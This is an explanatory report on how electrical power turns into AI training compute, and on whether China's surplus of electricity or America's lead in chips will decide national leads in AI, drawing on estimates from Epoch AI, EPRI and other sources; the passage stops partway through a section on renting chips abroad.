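# Electricity, data-centre scale and national leads in AI development

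## How electricity becomes computing power for training AI

Frontier AI systems are those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Companies train them by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and the largest data centres for this work now need as much electricity as a big American city. This has made power supply a matter of national rivalry. Some analysts expect the country that can add electricity fastest, usually China in these arguments, to pull months ahead. Others answer that chips are scarcer than power, or that a lead resting on a few giant data centres is fragile because rivals can see and attack those sites. All of these arguments depend on how electrical power is converted into calculation, or compute.

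### From the power plant to the chip

Power is the rate at which energy is used, measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates that one gigawatt powers about a million American homes.

A data centre takes electricity from the public grid through a substation, from power plants on its own land, or from both. Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, was to start on gas turbines at the site and add a grid connection as it grew, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Diesel generators supply backup power during outages. The plans for one of the sites that Amazon is building for the AI developer Anthropic include 238 of them.

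Inside the data centre, the power goes to racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall. Chips training the same model constantly exchange data, so builders pack them close together. A standard Nvidia rack of 72 chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, and nearly all of that power becomes heat. Air cannot carry away that much heat, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to a loop of water. Chillers or cooling towers outside the building then release it.

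Epoch AI estimates that the main AI chips use about 40% of a site's peak power. The rest goes to other processors, networking, electrical losses and cooling. Press reports can therefore give two different sizes for the same site, depending on whether they use IT power or total facility power. IT power is what the site can deliver to its computing equipment, while total facility power also includes cooling, lighting and losses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the total at 1.2 times IT power for the big cloud companies and 1.4 times for everyone else, unless there is better evidence about a particular site. A company that announces a "gigawatt campus" may mean total facility power, and may mean the finished campus rather than what is running today.

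Chips use electricity to do arithmetic. A language model is a very large set of numbers, and training means repeatedly adjusting those numbers as the model processes vast amounts of text and other data. Every adjustment requires multiplications and additions, and the industry measures compute by counting these operations. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, uses the same kinds of chips but does not need a large cluster (a group of chips networked to work on one job). Developers want bigger training runs because models have so far improved fairly predictably with more training compute, though how many months of lead the extra compute provides is a separate question.

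A recent frontier training run took around 10²⁶ operations, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, that many operations would take about 400 million years.

### The arithmetic of a one-gigawatt site

Two lines connect the power supply to the model:

number of chips = site power ÷ total power per chip

operations = number of chips × peak rate × share of peak achieved × seconds

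A site with 1 GW of IT power could run roughly 700,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip until late 2024, at about 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and networking. Each chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but real training runs get perhaps 40% of that, because chips wait for data and for one another, and some of them break. Over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the site would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations, some two dozen times Ostrovsky's figure.

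The 1.4 kilowatts is the easiest input to get wrong, since the H100 itself is rated at only 700 watts. A common server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute. Adding Epoch's usual 14% for other IT equipment brings that to about 1.45 kilowatts. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis has equated 10 GW of IT power with 7.3 million H100s, or 1.37 kilowatts each. Colossus 1, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), had 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, 139 MW of IT power, or 1.39 kilowatts per chip. Epoch may have worked out the power partly from the chip count, so this is not a fully independent check. None of these figures includes cooling.

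The peak rate depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on less precise 8-bit ones. In 2025 EPRI wrote that most recent models used 16-bit numbers but that a switch to 8-bit was coming. Epoch AI now believes that most frontier training runs use 8-bit. Switching gives a little less than double the computing power, because developers achieve up to 35% of the peak rate in 8-bit, compared with 40% in 16-bit, according to SemiAnalysis. At the 8-bit rate, SemiAnalysis estimates that 100,000 H100s would do about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Seven times as many chips would do 4.2 × 10²⁷, which matches the result from the formula.

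A hundred days is an ordinary length for a training run. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days, and xAI may have trained Grok 3 for around 120.

Changing one input at a time moves the answer like this:

| Change to the example | H100s, or the equivalent | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Chips achieve only 30% of peak | 700,000 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |
| 8-bit numbers, 35% of peak | 700,000 | 4.2 × 10²⁷ |
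| The 1 GW has to cover cooling as well (divide by 1.4) | 510,000 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2 | 1.2 million | 4.0 × 10²⁷ |

The last row reflects newer hardware. Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100, draws 1,000 watts instead of 700 but does well over twice as many operations per second, so it does about 60% more computation per watt. To compare sites with different chips, Epoch converts their computing capacity into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak performance in 8-bit arithmetic. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer site, has an estimated 946 MW of IT power for about 1.1 million H100e, or 0.86 kilowatts per H100e. If the gigawatt site used chips like those and trained in 8-bit arithmetic, its total would be close to 7 × 10²⁷ operations.

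These are all upper limits on the computing power one site could put into one model, because companies also need their chips for inference, experiments and models that they never release. Ostrovsky reports that OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai each used less than a quarter of their research and development compute for final training runs.

### How large the sites are, and how fast they grow

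Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. It multiplied the number of chips that the five largest makers had sold since 2022 by each chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to cover everything else in the building. The sites would draw that much if every chip ran at full power, but actual use is lower. Our World in Data, citing the International Energy Agency, reports that data centres of all kinds use about 485 terawatt-hours a year, a third of it in AI-focused ones. That third is an average draw of about 18 GW.

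The largest site in November 2026 was the campus that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it at about 1,037 MW of IT power, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 MW and Stargate Abilene at 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. New Carlisle was already the largest site at the end of 2025, with 626 MW, but even with cooling added, that was only about 2.5% of the world total of 30 GW. Giant sites matter because they make very large single training runs possible, though most of the world's compute is elsewhere.

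Epoch AI estimates that since mid-2024 the record for IT power at one site has grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year, doubling every ten months, while the record for compute at one site has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months. Compute has grown faster because builders use the extra power to run newer chips, which do more computation per watt. Growth in compute is therefore growth in power multiplied by growth in efficiency. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives efficiency growth of about 40% a year, which matches the rate of improvement that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives for AI hardware.

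Compute per megawatt varies between sites as well as over time. In March 2026 New Carlisle had 910 MW of IT power and about 690,000 H100e. Colossus 2 has about 60% more compute with nearly the same power, because Amazon fills New Carlisle with chips of its own design. It is therefore hard to estimate a developer's or a country's compute from its megawatts without knowing which chips it uses.

The doubling times of ten months for power and seven months for compute are less certain than such precise figures suggest. The power trend is based on six records, two of which New Carlisle set by breaking its own previous record. Epoch expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. When its researchers added random errors of roughly that size to the data and fitted the trend again, power growth ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 times a year. A similar exercise for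 compute gave 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. The finding that compute grows faster than power is more certain, because chip specifications show the improvement in chips.

### The 2025 forecast for single training runs

In August 2025 Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the largest training runs would need 1–2 GW each by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030. The biggest runs known at the time, for xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, had used a cluster with a peak capacity of around 150 MW. These figures are for total facility power, including cooling.

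The forecast reverses the formula above, dividing growth in compute by growth in run length and chip efficiency to find growth in power. In the years before the forecast, compute for frontier runs had grown about fourfold a year, run lengths by 26% and chip efficiency by 40%, which implies power growth of about 2.3 times a year (4 ÷ 1.26 ÷ 1.4). For the years to 2030, Epoch's researchers assumed that compute would grow 4.2 times a year and efficiency by 33–52%. They cut the growth in run length to 10–20% because competitors were releasing models every couple of months, and a run of more than 14 or 15 months loses to one that starts later with better hardware and algorithms. Repeated random draws from these ranges gave power growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, with a central value of 2.6. Five years of growth at these rates, from a trendline value of about 80 MW at the start of 2025, gives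 4–16 GW.

The assumption about the length of training runs is weak. It pushes the forecast above the historical trend, but EPRI concedes that developers who cannot train for longer may accept slower growth in compute instead of building bigger clusters. The researchers also did not model whether anyone could deliver that much power.

Construction has kept pace with forecasts so far. The largest site has grown 2.3 times a year, which is within the forecast range, although both figures come from Epoch, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they came from independent sources. EPRI listed Stargate Abilene at 1.2 GW for 2026, and its 824 MW of IT power comes to about 1.15 GW with cooling. Total capacity has run well ahead of forecasts. Forecasters put the world at 10 GW in 2025, while Epoch counted 30 GW at the end of that year. Part of the gap must come from different dates and methods,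 but expectations have also risen. In 2025, Epoch AI thought more than 50 GW of AI capacity in the United States was plausible by 2030; Ostrovsky's extrapolation from July 2026 is 100 GW.

It is much harder to tell whether training runs have grown on schedule. Grok 3 took roughly 4 × 10²⁶ operations, and with growth of 4.2 times a year, the largest run of mid-2026 should have reached about 3 × 10²⁷. Ostrovsky's figure of 10²⁶ is far lower, but it is a round number for typical frontier runs, not the largest one. Developers also disclose little, so the gap does not show that the trend has broken. It is still a reason not to assume that a gigawatt site is used for training runs that draw a gigawatt.

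The largest data centre due in 2028 is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW of IT power, about half of what the trend predicts for that date. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a slowdown. Even if power growth slows, compute growth may not, because newer sites may need less power per unit of compute. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should have about 1.7 GW of IT power in early 2028, and Epoch AI projected 3.7 million H100 equivalents there, which is less than half a kilowatt each. Including cooling, Fairwater would draw around 2.7 GW, which is more than the forecast for a training run in 2028. The low end of the 2030 forecast is only about 50% more than Fairwater would draw. The high end is 16 GW, more than twice the output of the largest power plant in the United States, which generates about 7 GW, so a run of that size would probably need several linked sites.

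## The view that plentiful electricity will put China ahead

The people who expect electricity to put China ahead mostly accept that the United States leads in AI today. Their argument is about the next few years, and it has four steps:

1. Frontier AI systems need power in very large blocks, a gigawatt or more at a single site.
2. China adds generating capacity several times faster than the United States, and already has more than it uses.
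3. Chips are scarce now, but electricity will become the scarcer input.
4. The country with power to spare can therefore build larger clusters, and build them sooner.

This view depends mostly on its claim about chips, which its supporters interpret in different ways. Some expect the world's chip factories to produce more chips than American data centres can power. Others think China can make up for worse chips by running more of them.

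### Who holds the view, and when they expect it to come true

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the case in June 2024 in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he projected that the largest training clusters would draw about 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030. A 100 GW cluster would use more than a fifth of US electricity production. He thought chips were a smaller constraint, because AI chips then made up less than 10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker.

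In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another essay in the series, he noted that China had built about as much new electricity capacity in ten years as the entire United States has. He found it "quite plausible" that China would "simply outbuild the US" on the largest clusters. He considered China's own chips good enough, even though Chinese factories used an older process. He estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B was only two to three times worse for the money than an equivalent Nvidia chip.

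Aschenbrenner's figure of 1 GW for 2026 has held up well, since New Carlisle passed 1 GW that year. His 10 GW for 2028 looks too high, because Fairwater should have less than a quarter of that. For 2030, EPRI and Epoch AI forecast 4–16 GW, far below his 100 GW. The United States added 51 GW of capacity in 2024. At that rate, a 100 GW cluster would use about two years of additions, while a cluster of 4–16 GW would use about one to four months' worth. China's ability to outbuild the United States is therefore a much bigger advantage if clusters get as big as Aschenbrenner expected.

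Aschenbrenner was also warning Americans, not predicting that they would lose. He calculated that 40 drilling rigs could build up enough gas production for 100 GW in less than a year, and that the power plants would take about two years. The estimate for the plants now looks optimistic, because the wait for large gas turbines had reached six years by May 2026, according to Dubach in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. Aschenbrenner also thought that America's better algorithms might be as valuable as having a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, unless China stole them.

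OpenAI gave this idea its slogan, the "Electron Gap", in a September 2025 policy paper, *Electrons Are Destiny*. A month later its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), told the White House that the United States "cannot maintain its AI advantage if the 'electron gap' with the PRC persists". The company also wrote in a public post, *Seizing the AI opportunity*, that "Electrons are the new oil". Lehane asked for a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year, with tax credits, loans and faster permits to help reach it. OpenAI was planning nearly 7 GW of data centres at the time and stood to gain from all of these measures.

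Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race". Tom's Hardware's *China is going to win the AI race* reported that he attributed this to Western cynicism and export controls as well as China's easier access to energy. A month later, at a think tank in Washington, he called the remark "a very good headline" but said his disclaimers had been left out. In the same talk, transcribed in CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), he described AI as a five-layer cake of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. He said that China has twice as much energy as the United States and builds much faster, but that the United States is "generations ahead" on chips and about six months ahead on frontier models.

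Huang expects the gap in chips to close. He said that China's semiconductor industry has been doubling every year while the rest of the world's grows by 20–30%. At those rates, a tenfold gap in output would disappear in about five years, although China's chips might still not be as good. Huang also wants permission to sell Nvidia's chips in China, and much of what he said that day supported his case for it.

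Elon Musk gave the earliest date for the shortage. At Davos on 22 January 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he called electrical power the limiting factor for AI and said that "maybe even later this year" companies would be making "more chips than we can turn on", except in China. He claimed that China installs over 1,000 GW of solar panels a year. He divided that figure by four or five to allow for nights and clouds and got about 250 GW of steady power, half of average US consumption.

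Musk's starting figure is far too high. *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026), a Bloomberg article republished by the trade site Energy Connects, cites National Energy Administration figures showing that China added 543 GW of capacity in 2025 across all technologies. Even if all of that had been solar, Musk's method would give 110–135 GW of steady power, which is still about a quarter of average US consumption, added in one year. A larger problem with his argument is that China can't use this electricity for AI unless it can buy or make enough chips. If Nvidia chips sit unpowered in Texas, that slows American companies but doesn't give China more chips.

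Chinese state media made the case again in the autumn of 2026. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), published in the Global Times in September, compared the AI race to a wooden barrel, which holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. It argued that America's shortest stave is electricity, which limits how far the country can use its advantage in chips and frontier models. Beijing Review's *The Race to Power AI* (2026), from late November, put more weight on coordination, because a new data centre is useless until it is connected to the grid. In March, Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, had told China Daily (2026) that Beijing was using cheap electricity to offset American controls on chip exports. Under Lin's argument, Chinese chips need not match Nvidia's as long as China makes enough of them and accepts the higher power bill.

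None of these people expects China to take the lead immediately. Musk expected the power shortage within months, but according to *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026), he spoke only of China ending up with far more computing power than everyone else. Aschenbrenner thought that power was already the tightest constraint in 2024, but his scenario of China outbuilding the United States concerns the giant clusters of about 2030. Lehane mentioned 2030 as China's own target date for overtaking, and Huang gave no date. So the usual position is that America is short of power now and that China could benefit around 2030 or later. None of the four says how many months of lead the extra power would give China.

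### How large the advantage is

| | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated in 2025 | 10.6 trillion kWh | about 4.4 trillion kWh | Yew and Wen |
| Capacity added in 2024 | 429 GW | 51 GW | Lehane |
| Additions over five years from 2026, BloombergNEF projection | 3,400 GW | nearly 600 GW | Energy Connects |
| Data centres' share of growth in demand, 2024–2030, BloombergNEF projection | 6% | 38% | Energy Connects |

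The US figures for generation and future additions are calculated from ratios in the sources. BloombergNEF, an energy research company, expects China to add "almost six times" as much capacity as the United States. That still means the United States would add well over 100 GW a year, so BloombergNEF is not forecasting American stagnation. This is more than the target that OpenAI presented as a national mobilisation, although the two may count capacity differently.

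BloombergNEF's projection for China is also much higher than the government's own plan. Yew and Wen report that the five-year plan for 2026–2030 aims to add 1,500 GW, or 300 GW a year, far below the 543 GW added in 2025. Even at the planned pace, China would add about six times as much each year as the United States did in 2024.

AI development depends on how much power is left after other users' demand is met. One measure of this is the reserve margin, which is a grid's capacity beyond peak demand, as a percentage of that demand. In *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025), David Fishman, a consultant on Chinese electricity, said that China's margin has never fallen below 80–100%, compared with about 15% for a typical regional grid in the United States. He said Chinese planners see data centres as a way to "soak up oversupply".

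Analysts at Goldman Sachs estimated in November 2025 that by 2030 China would have spare power capacity of more than three times the world's data-centre demand. The International Energy Agency expects data centres worldwide to use around 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 GW. If Goldman used a similar figure, its estimate comes to over 300 GW.

Estimates of how much electricity China's data centres will need vary a lot, but all are small next to the country's supply. BloombergNEF projects 2% of national demand in 2030. The brokerage Bernstein expects 3%, and the official projection that Li cites is about 6%, or 800 terawatt-hours. Ma reports in *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently* that the investment bank Macquarie put AI's needs through 2030 at 1–5% of the power China had added over the previous five years, and 50–70% of what the United States had added.

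### Cheap power is a smaller advantage than plentiful power

Chinese industry pays about 30% less for electricity than American industry on average, according to Bank of America figures in Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*. A translated analysis by the Chinese firm Weijin Research, published in Ma's newsletter, gives a bigger gap for some data centres. Those that use Chinese chips in government-designated computing hubs can get subsidised power at under 0.4 yuan (about 5.6 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, while American industry pays an average of 9.1 cents. Huang estimated at the think tank that American chip factories pay "four to eight times" as much as their Chinese competitors, a far bigger gap than the one between the published prices.

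Less efficient chips can wipe out the difference. Weijin compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Chinese chips, with Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack. The Huawei system did about 1.7 times as much computation but used 3.9 times as much power, which works out at 2.3 times the electricity per operation. Multiplying by the ratio of the prices gives the relative cost:

2.3 × (5.6 ÷ 9.1) ≈ 1.4

So even with the subsidy, electricity for a given amount of computation costs about 40% more on the Huawei system. The comparison uses hardware from 2025 and leaves out cooling.

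Andy Xie, an independent economist in Shanghai, thinks price will decide the contest. In *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*, Xie (2026) argues that AI models are becoming interchangeable, so companies will soon compete on cost, and that electricity is the main cost. The claim about electricity looks wrong for a new cluster. Aschenbrenner put the price of an H100 at about $25,000 and the rest of the cluster at about the same amount per chip. Spread over five years, that is $10,000 a year per chip. At 1.4 kilowatts and the American industrial price, the electricity costs about $1,100 a year. Paying China's subsidised rate instead would save around $430, or 4% of the total. A developer would lose far more by leaving the chips idle for a few months while waiting for a grid connection. The serious form of the argument is therefore about how much power a country can deliver,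 and how soon.

### From rated capacity to usable power

A power plant's capacity is the most it can produce, and solar panels produce nothing at night. According to Ember, a think tank cited by Reuters, China had about three times as much installed capacity as the United States in 2024 but generated only a little more than twice as much electricity. On average, a gigawatt of capacity in China therefore generates about a fifth less electricity over a year than a gigawatt in the United States. Some of the shortfall comes from idle coal plants. These are a real reserve, and Fishman says that China could run them if AI demand outgrew new renewable supply. His reserve margin is harder to interpret because Roytburg does not report how Fishman counts solar and wind. If he counts them at full rated capacity, the margin on a still winter evening would be much smaller than 80%.

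Other users will also take most of the new supply. Bernstein expects Chinese consumption to reach 13,500 terawatt-hours by 2030 as factories switch from fossil fuels to electricity and drivers buy electric cars. That is about 330 GW more continuous demand than in 2025. The 1,500 GW of new capacity in the five-year plan should cover it. Two-thirds of that capacity is renewable, and dividing it by Musk's factor of four or five gives 200–250 GW of steady power. The other 500 GW of plant would have to supply the remaining 80–130 GW. That would leave some power for AI, but far less than the 1,500 GW figure suggests.

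Location is a harder problem, because China's best sun and wind are in the west, while most of its people and factories are in the east. When the lines between them get congested, grid operators curtail solar and wind farms, meaning they refuse some of their power. Reuters reports that 6.6% of solar power was curtailed nationally in the first half of 2025, up from 3.9% a year earlier. In Tibet the rates were 34% for solar and 30% for wind. Curtailment is evidence for both sides, since it shows that China has unused electricity but cannot get it to the people who want it.

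The government is building transmission lines to address this. Li counts 43 ultra-high-voltage lines in service by July 2026 and more than 380 GW of transmission capacity between regions, and credits China with a "nationally unified grid". Anders Hove of the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies disputes this. He told Al Jazeera in *China's secret weapon in AI race with US* that officials dispatch power mainly province by province, which keeps electricity from flowing freely between regions. Most data centres are still in and around eastern cities such as Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, which have supply difficulties and have restricted new data centres. Fishman told Bloomberg that connecting a new data centre to the grid is "a non-issue in China". He may well be right about the country as a whole, but it is an issue for a company that wants its servers close to users in Shanghai.

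### Eastern Data, Western Computing

China's response is to locate data centres near the power supply. In May 2021 the government outlined a programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing, reasoning that data is cheaper to send across the country than electricity. Xie says transmission from the western deserts to the eastern industrial belt can easily double the cost of power. Beijing Review reports that building and running a data centre in the west costs 50–70% as much as in the east. The programme sends work that can wait, such as training models and storing data, to the west and keeps services that need an instant response near their users.

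A lot of construction has followed. Beijing Review says that a large proportion of the computing capacity China added between 2021 and 2025 was in the west, and that western centres are taking on more training work. According to Li, two cities in Inner Mongolia signed 13 projects worth 136 billion yuan (about $20 billion) in August 2026, with companies including ByteDance's cloud business and the chip designer Cambricon. Developers are also starting to connect data centres directly to renewable plants. A project that began in May 2026 at Zhongwei, in the north-western region of Ningxia, has 500 MW of solar panels and plans for 1.5 GW of wind turbines. At Musk's discount, the panels would supply 100–125 MW of steady power, which is small compared with the demand of the largest American sites. Despite the programme, about 70% of the electricity used by China's data centres still comes from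 coal.

Many of the data centres have been underused. Reuters found that some were running at as little as 20% of capacity, and that links to the east were too slow for tasks that need real-time responses. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* (2026), published by an Australian defence think tank, attributes part of the overbuilding to competition between governments within China and concludes that cheap power is not enough to produce a working computing network.

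Slow links are a much smaller problem for training, because no users are waiting for answers, so the west should suit the very large runs that the argument about national leads depends on. Yet China's first 100,000-chip cluster made entirely from domestic hardware, which opened in the summer of 2026, is in Zhengzhou, a big city in the populous centre of the country. Reuters notes that China has been slower than the United States to bring new computing power online, despite its plentiful electricity, and takes this as a sign that American chip controls are still a "formidable constraint".

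## The view that chips, not electricity, decide who leads

The arithmetic for a one-gigawatt site assumed that the owner could get as many chips as the site could power. Dropping that assumption gives:

chips running = the smaller of (power ÷ power per chip) and (chips available)

People who think chips decide who leads in AI argue that American companies are limited more by electricity and Chinese companies more by chip supply. If they're right, a new power plant in Texas leads to more AI, while one in Inner Mongolia only adds to the country's surplus electricity. Epoch AI and the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, have both made this case, mostly by estimating how much computing power Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, can produce.

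China seems to have far more data-centre space than good AI chips to put in it. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that the United States will have 56 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2026 and China more than 24 GW, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. Recent estimates of the American lead in AI compute are much higher, at around seven or nine to one. The comparison is rough, because the capacity figures cover data centres of all kinds, and published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15.

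### What the export controls restrict

Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, has limited China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, describes the controls as having grown "in fits and starts". The controls affect both main parts of an AI chip.

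The logic die does the arithmetic, and its performance depends heavily on how many transistors the factory can fit on it. That depends on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Huawei's chips, can't buy the best of these machines. Its densest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. In September 2026 Epoch AI forecast that SMIC would stay at about half of TSMC's density through 2030.

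The other part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies beside the logic die, with thousands of tiny wires between them. Without fast memory, the logic die spends much of its time waiting for data. Nvidia buys HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, but Chinese firms had already stockpiled about 13 million stacks. China's leading memory maker, CXMT, is only starting to produce HBM in volume.

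Memory is currently the tighter of the two limits. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It also estimated that SMIC could make tens of millions of logic dies a year if it used all that capacity for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Huawei has far too little HBM for that many dies.

Huawei has also obtained foreign chips despite the controls. According to Epoch AI, it bought roughly $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2024 through a shell company. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei's output in 2025 is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese factories can make by themselves.

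### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so the gap in computing power is far wider. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei will produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's total is just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch's range. Epoch attributes about 80% of China's domestic output to Huawei, so the whole Chinese industry, including other designers such as Cambricon, will produce perhaps 1.1 million H100 equivalents.

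Epoch built up Huawei's total from the memory available for each type of chip:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 0.5 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 0.76 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 0.5 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 0.5 |

Half of the chips don't use HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading users' prompts, a stage of inference that needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. Another third of the chips depend on foreign HBM, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. Epoch bases its smuggling figures on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors, and calls the figures highly speculative.

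The forecasts after 2026 depend mostly on memory:

| Year | Huawei's compute output | Memory supply assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | just under 4% of Nvidia's | All the sources above |
| 2026 | about 0.5% of Nvidia's | Chinese HBM only |
| 2028 | about 1% of Nvidia's | Chinese HBM only |
| 2028 | about 11% of Nvidia's | Chinese HBM, plus ten times as much smuggled |
| 2030 | 12–18% of Nvidia's *2028* output | Very fast growth in Chinese HBM |

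Epoch considers the smuggling scenario implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion. It included the scenario to show that even smuggling on that scale would leave Huawei far behind.

The rows for Chinese HBM alone improve only slowly because Nvidia's chips keep getting better. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computation per gigabyte, for a total gap of nearly 200 times. Epoch expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028 as CXMT expands, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should grow to 9 times, so the total gap would still be about 100 times.

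CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, gets similar results from different assumptions. It assumes Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, figures it calls very aggressive. Huawei's total compute still falls from 5% of Nvidia's to 4% and then 2%. CFR says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. This is consistent with its other figures if the increase is measured from 2025, because 80 million chips would be twenty times the four million assumed for 2027 and would bring Huawei to about 40% of Nvidia's compute.

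Huawei's individual chips aren't catching up with Nvidia's either. Nvidia's B300 does nearly seven times as much 4-bit arithmetic as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch expects the gap between the companies' best chips to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, is likely to be the first to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. In the same month as Epoch's report, Huawei announced a faster roadmap, with a sevenfold improvement over two generations instead of fourfold. Part of that gain comes from designing the chips for less precise arithmetic, so it won't help every kind of work equally. Somala and Bye (2026) took the new roadmap into account in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* and still expected Huawei to be around four years behind in 2030.

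### The gap between countries and between companies

China is much closer to the United States in total compute than Huawei is to Nvidia. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), puts it at roughly seven to one. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad, and projects a gap of six or seven to one in 2027 if the controls stay loose.

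These ratios are smaller than Huawei's 25-to-1 deficit because Chinese companies also use a lot of American chips. They have bought some legally, smuggled others and rented more in foreign data centres. The US government has licensed sales of Nvidia's H200, an improved H100, although the Chinese government is trying to do without American chips.

No one outside the companies has an exact count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that the US government can't tell how Chinese firms use American compute unless cloud providers have to identify their customers. H100e figures also leave out memory and software. Chinese chips usually fall short of their peak speed because Huawei's programming tools, CANN, are much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. The gap in useful computing power may therefore be somewhat larger than seven or nine to one.

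Figures for single companies are harder to find, but *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) describes a reported plan by the Chinese developer DeepSeek to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. At half an H100e each, those chips would provide about 80,000 H100e. Anthropic's site at New Carlisle already had more than eight times as much in March 2026. DeepSeek's order would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

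The gap in spending is smaller. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, roughly 4.5 times as much. This comparison doesn't account for a dollar buying less compute from Huawei than from Nvidia.

Parrack considers the objection that national totals could mislead if China pooled its compute in one project while American companies competed with one another. If the United States had nine units of compute, split evenly among five companies, and China had one unit, each American company would have 1.8 units, more than all of China. With ten American companies, each would have 0.9 units, slightly less than a Chinese project that used every chip in the country. That project would have to take chips away from every other Chinese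 user.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use Nvidia chips without importing them, for example by renting time on chips in Malaysia and sending its data there over the internet. For years American controls covered chip shipments but did not limit how much computing power a Chinese customer could rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026) pointed out that this loophole let Chinese customers rent more advanced chips than China could import, and that cloud providers did not publish how much they rented out.

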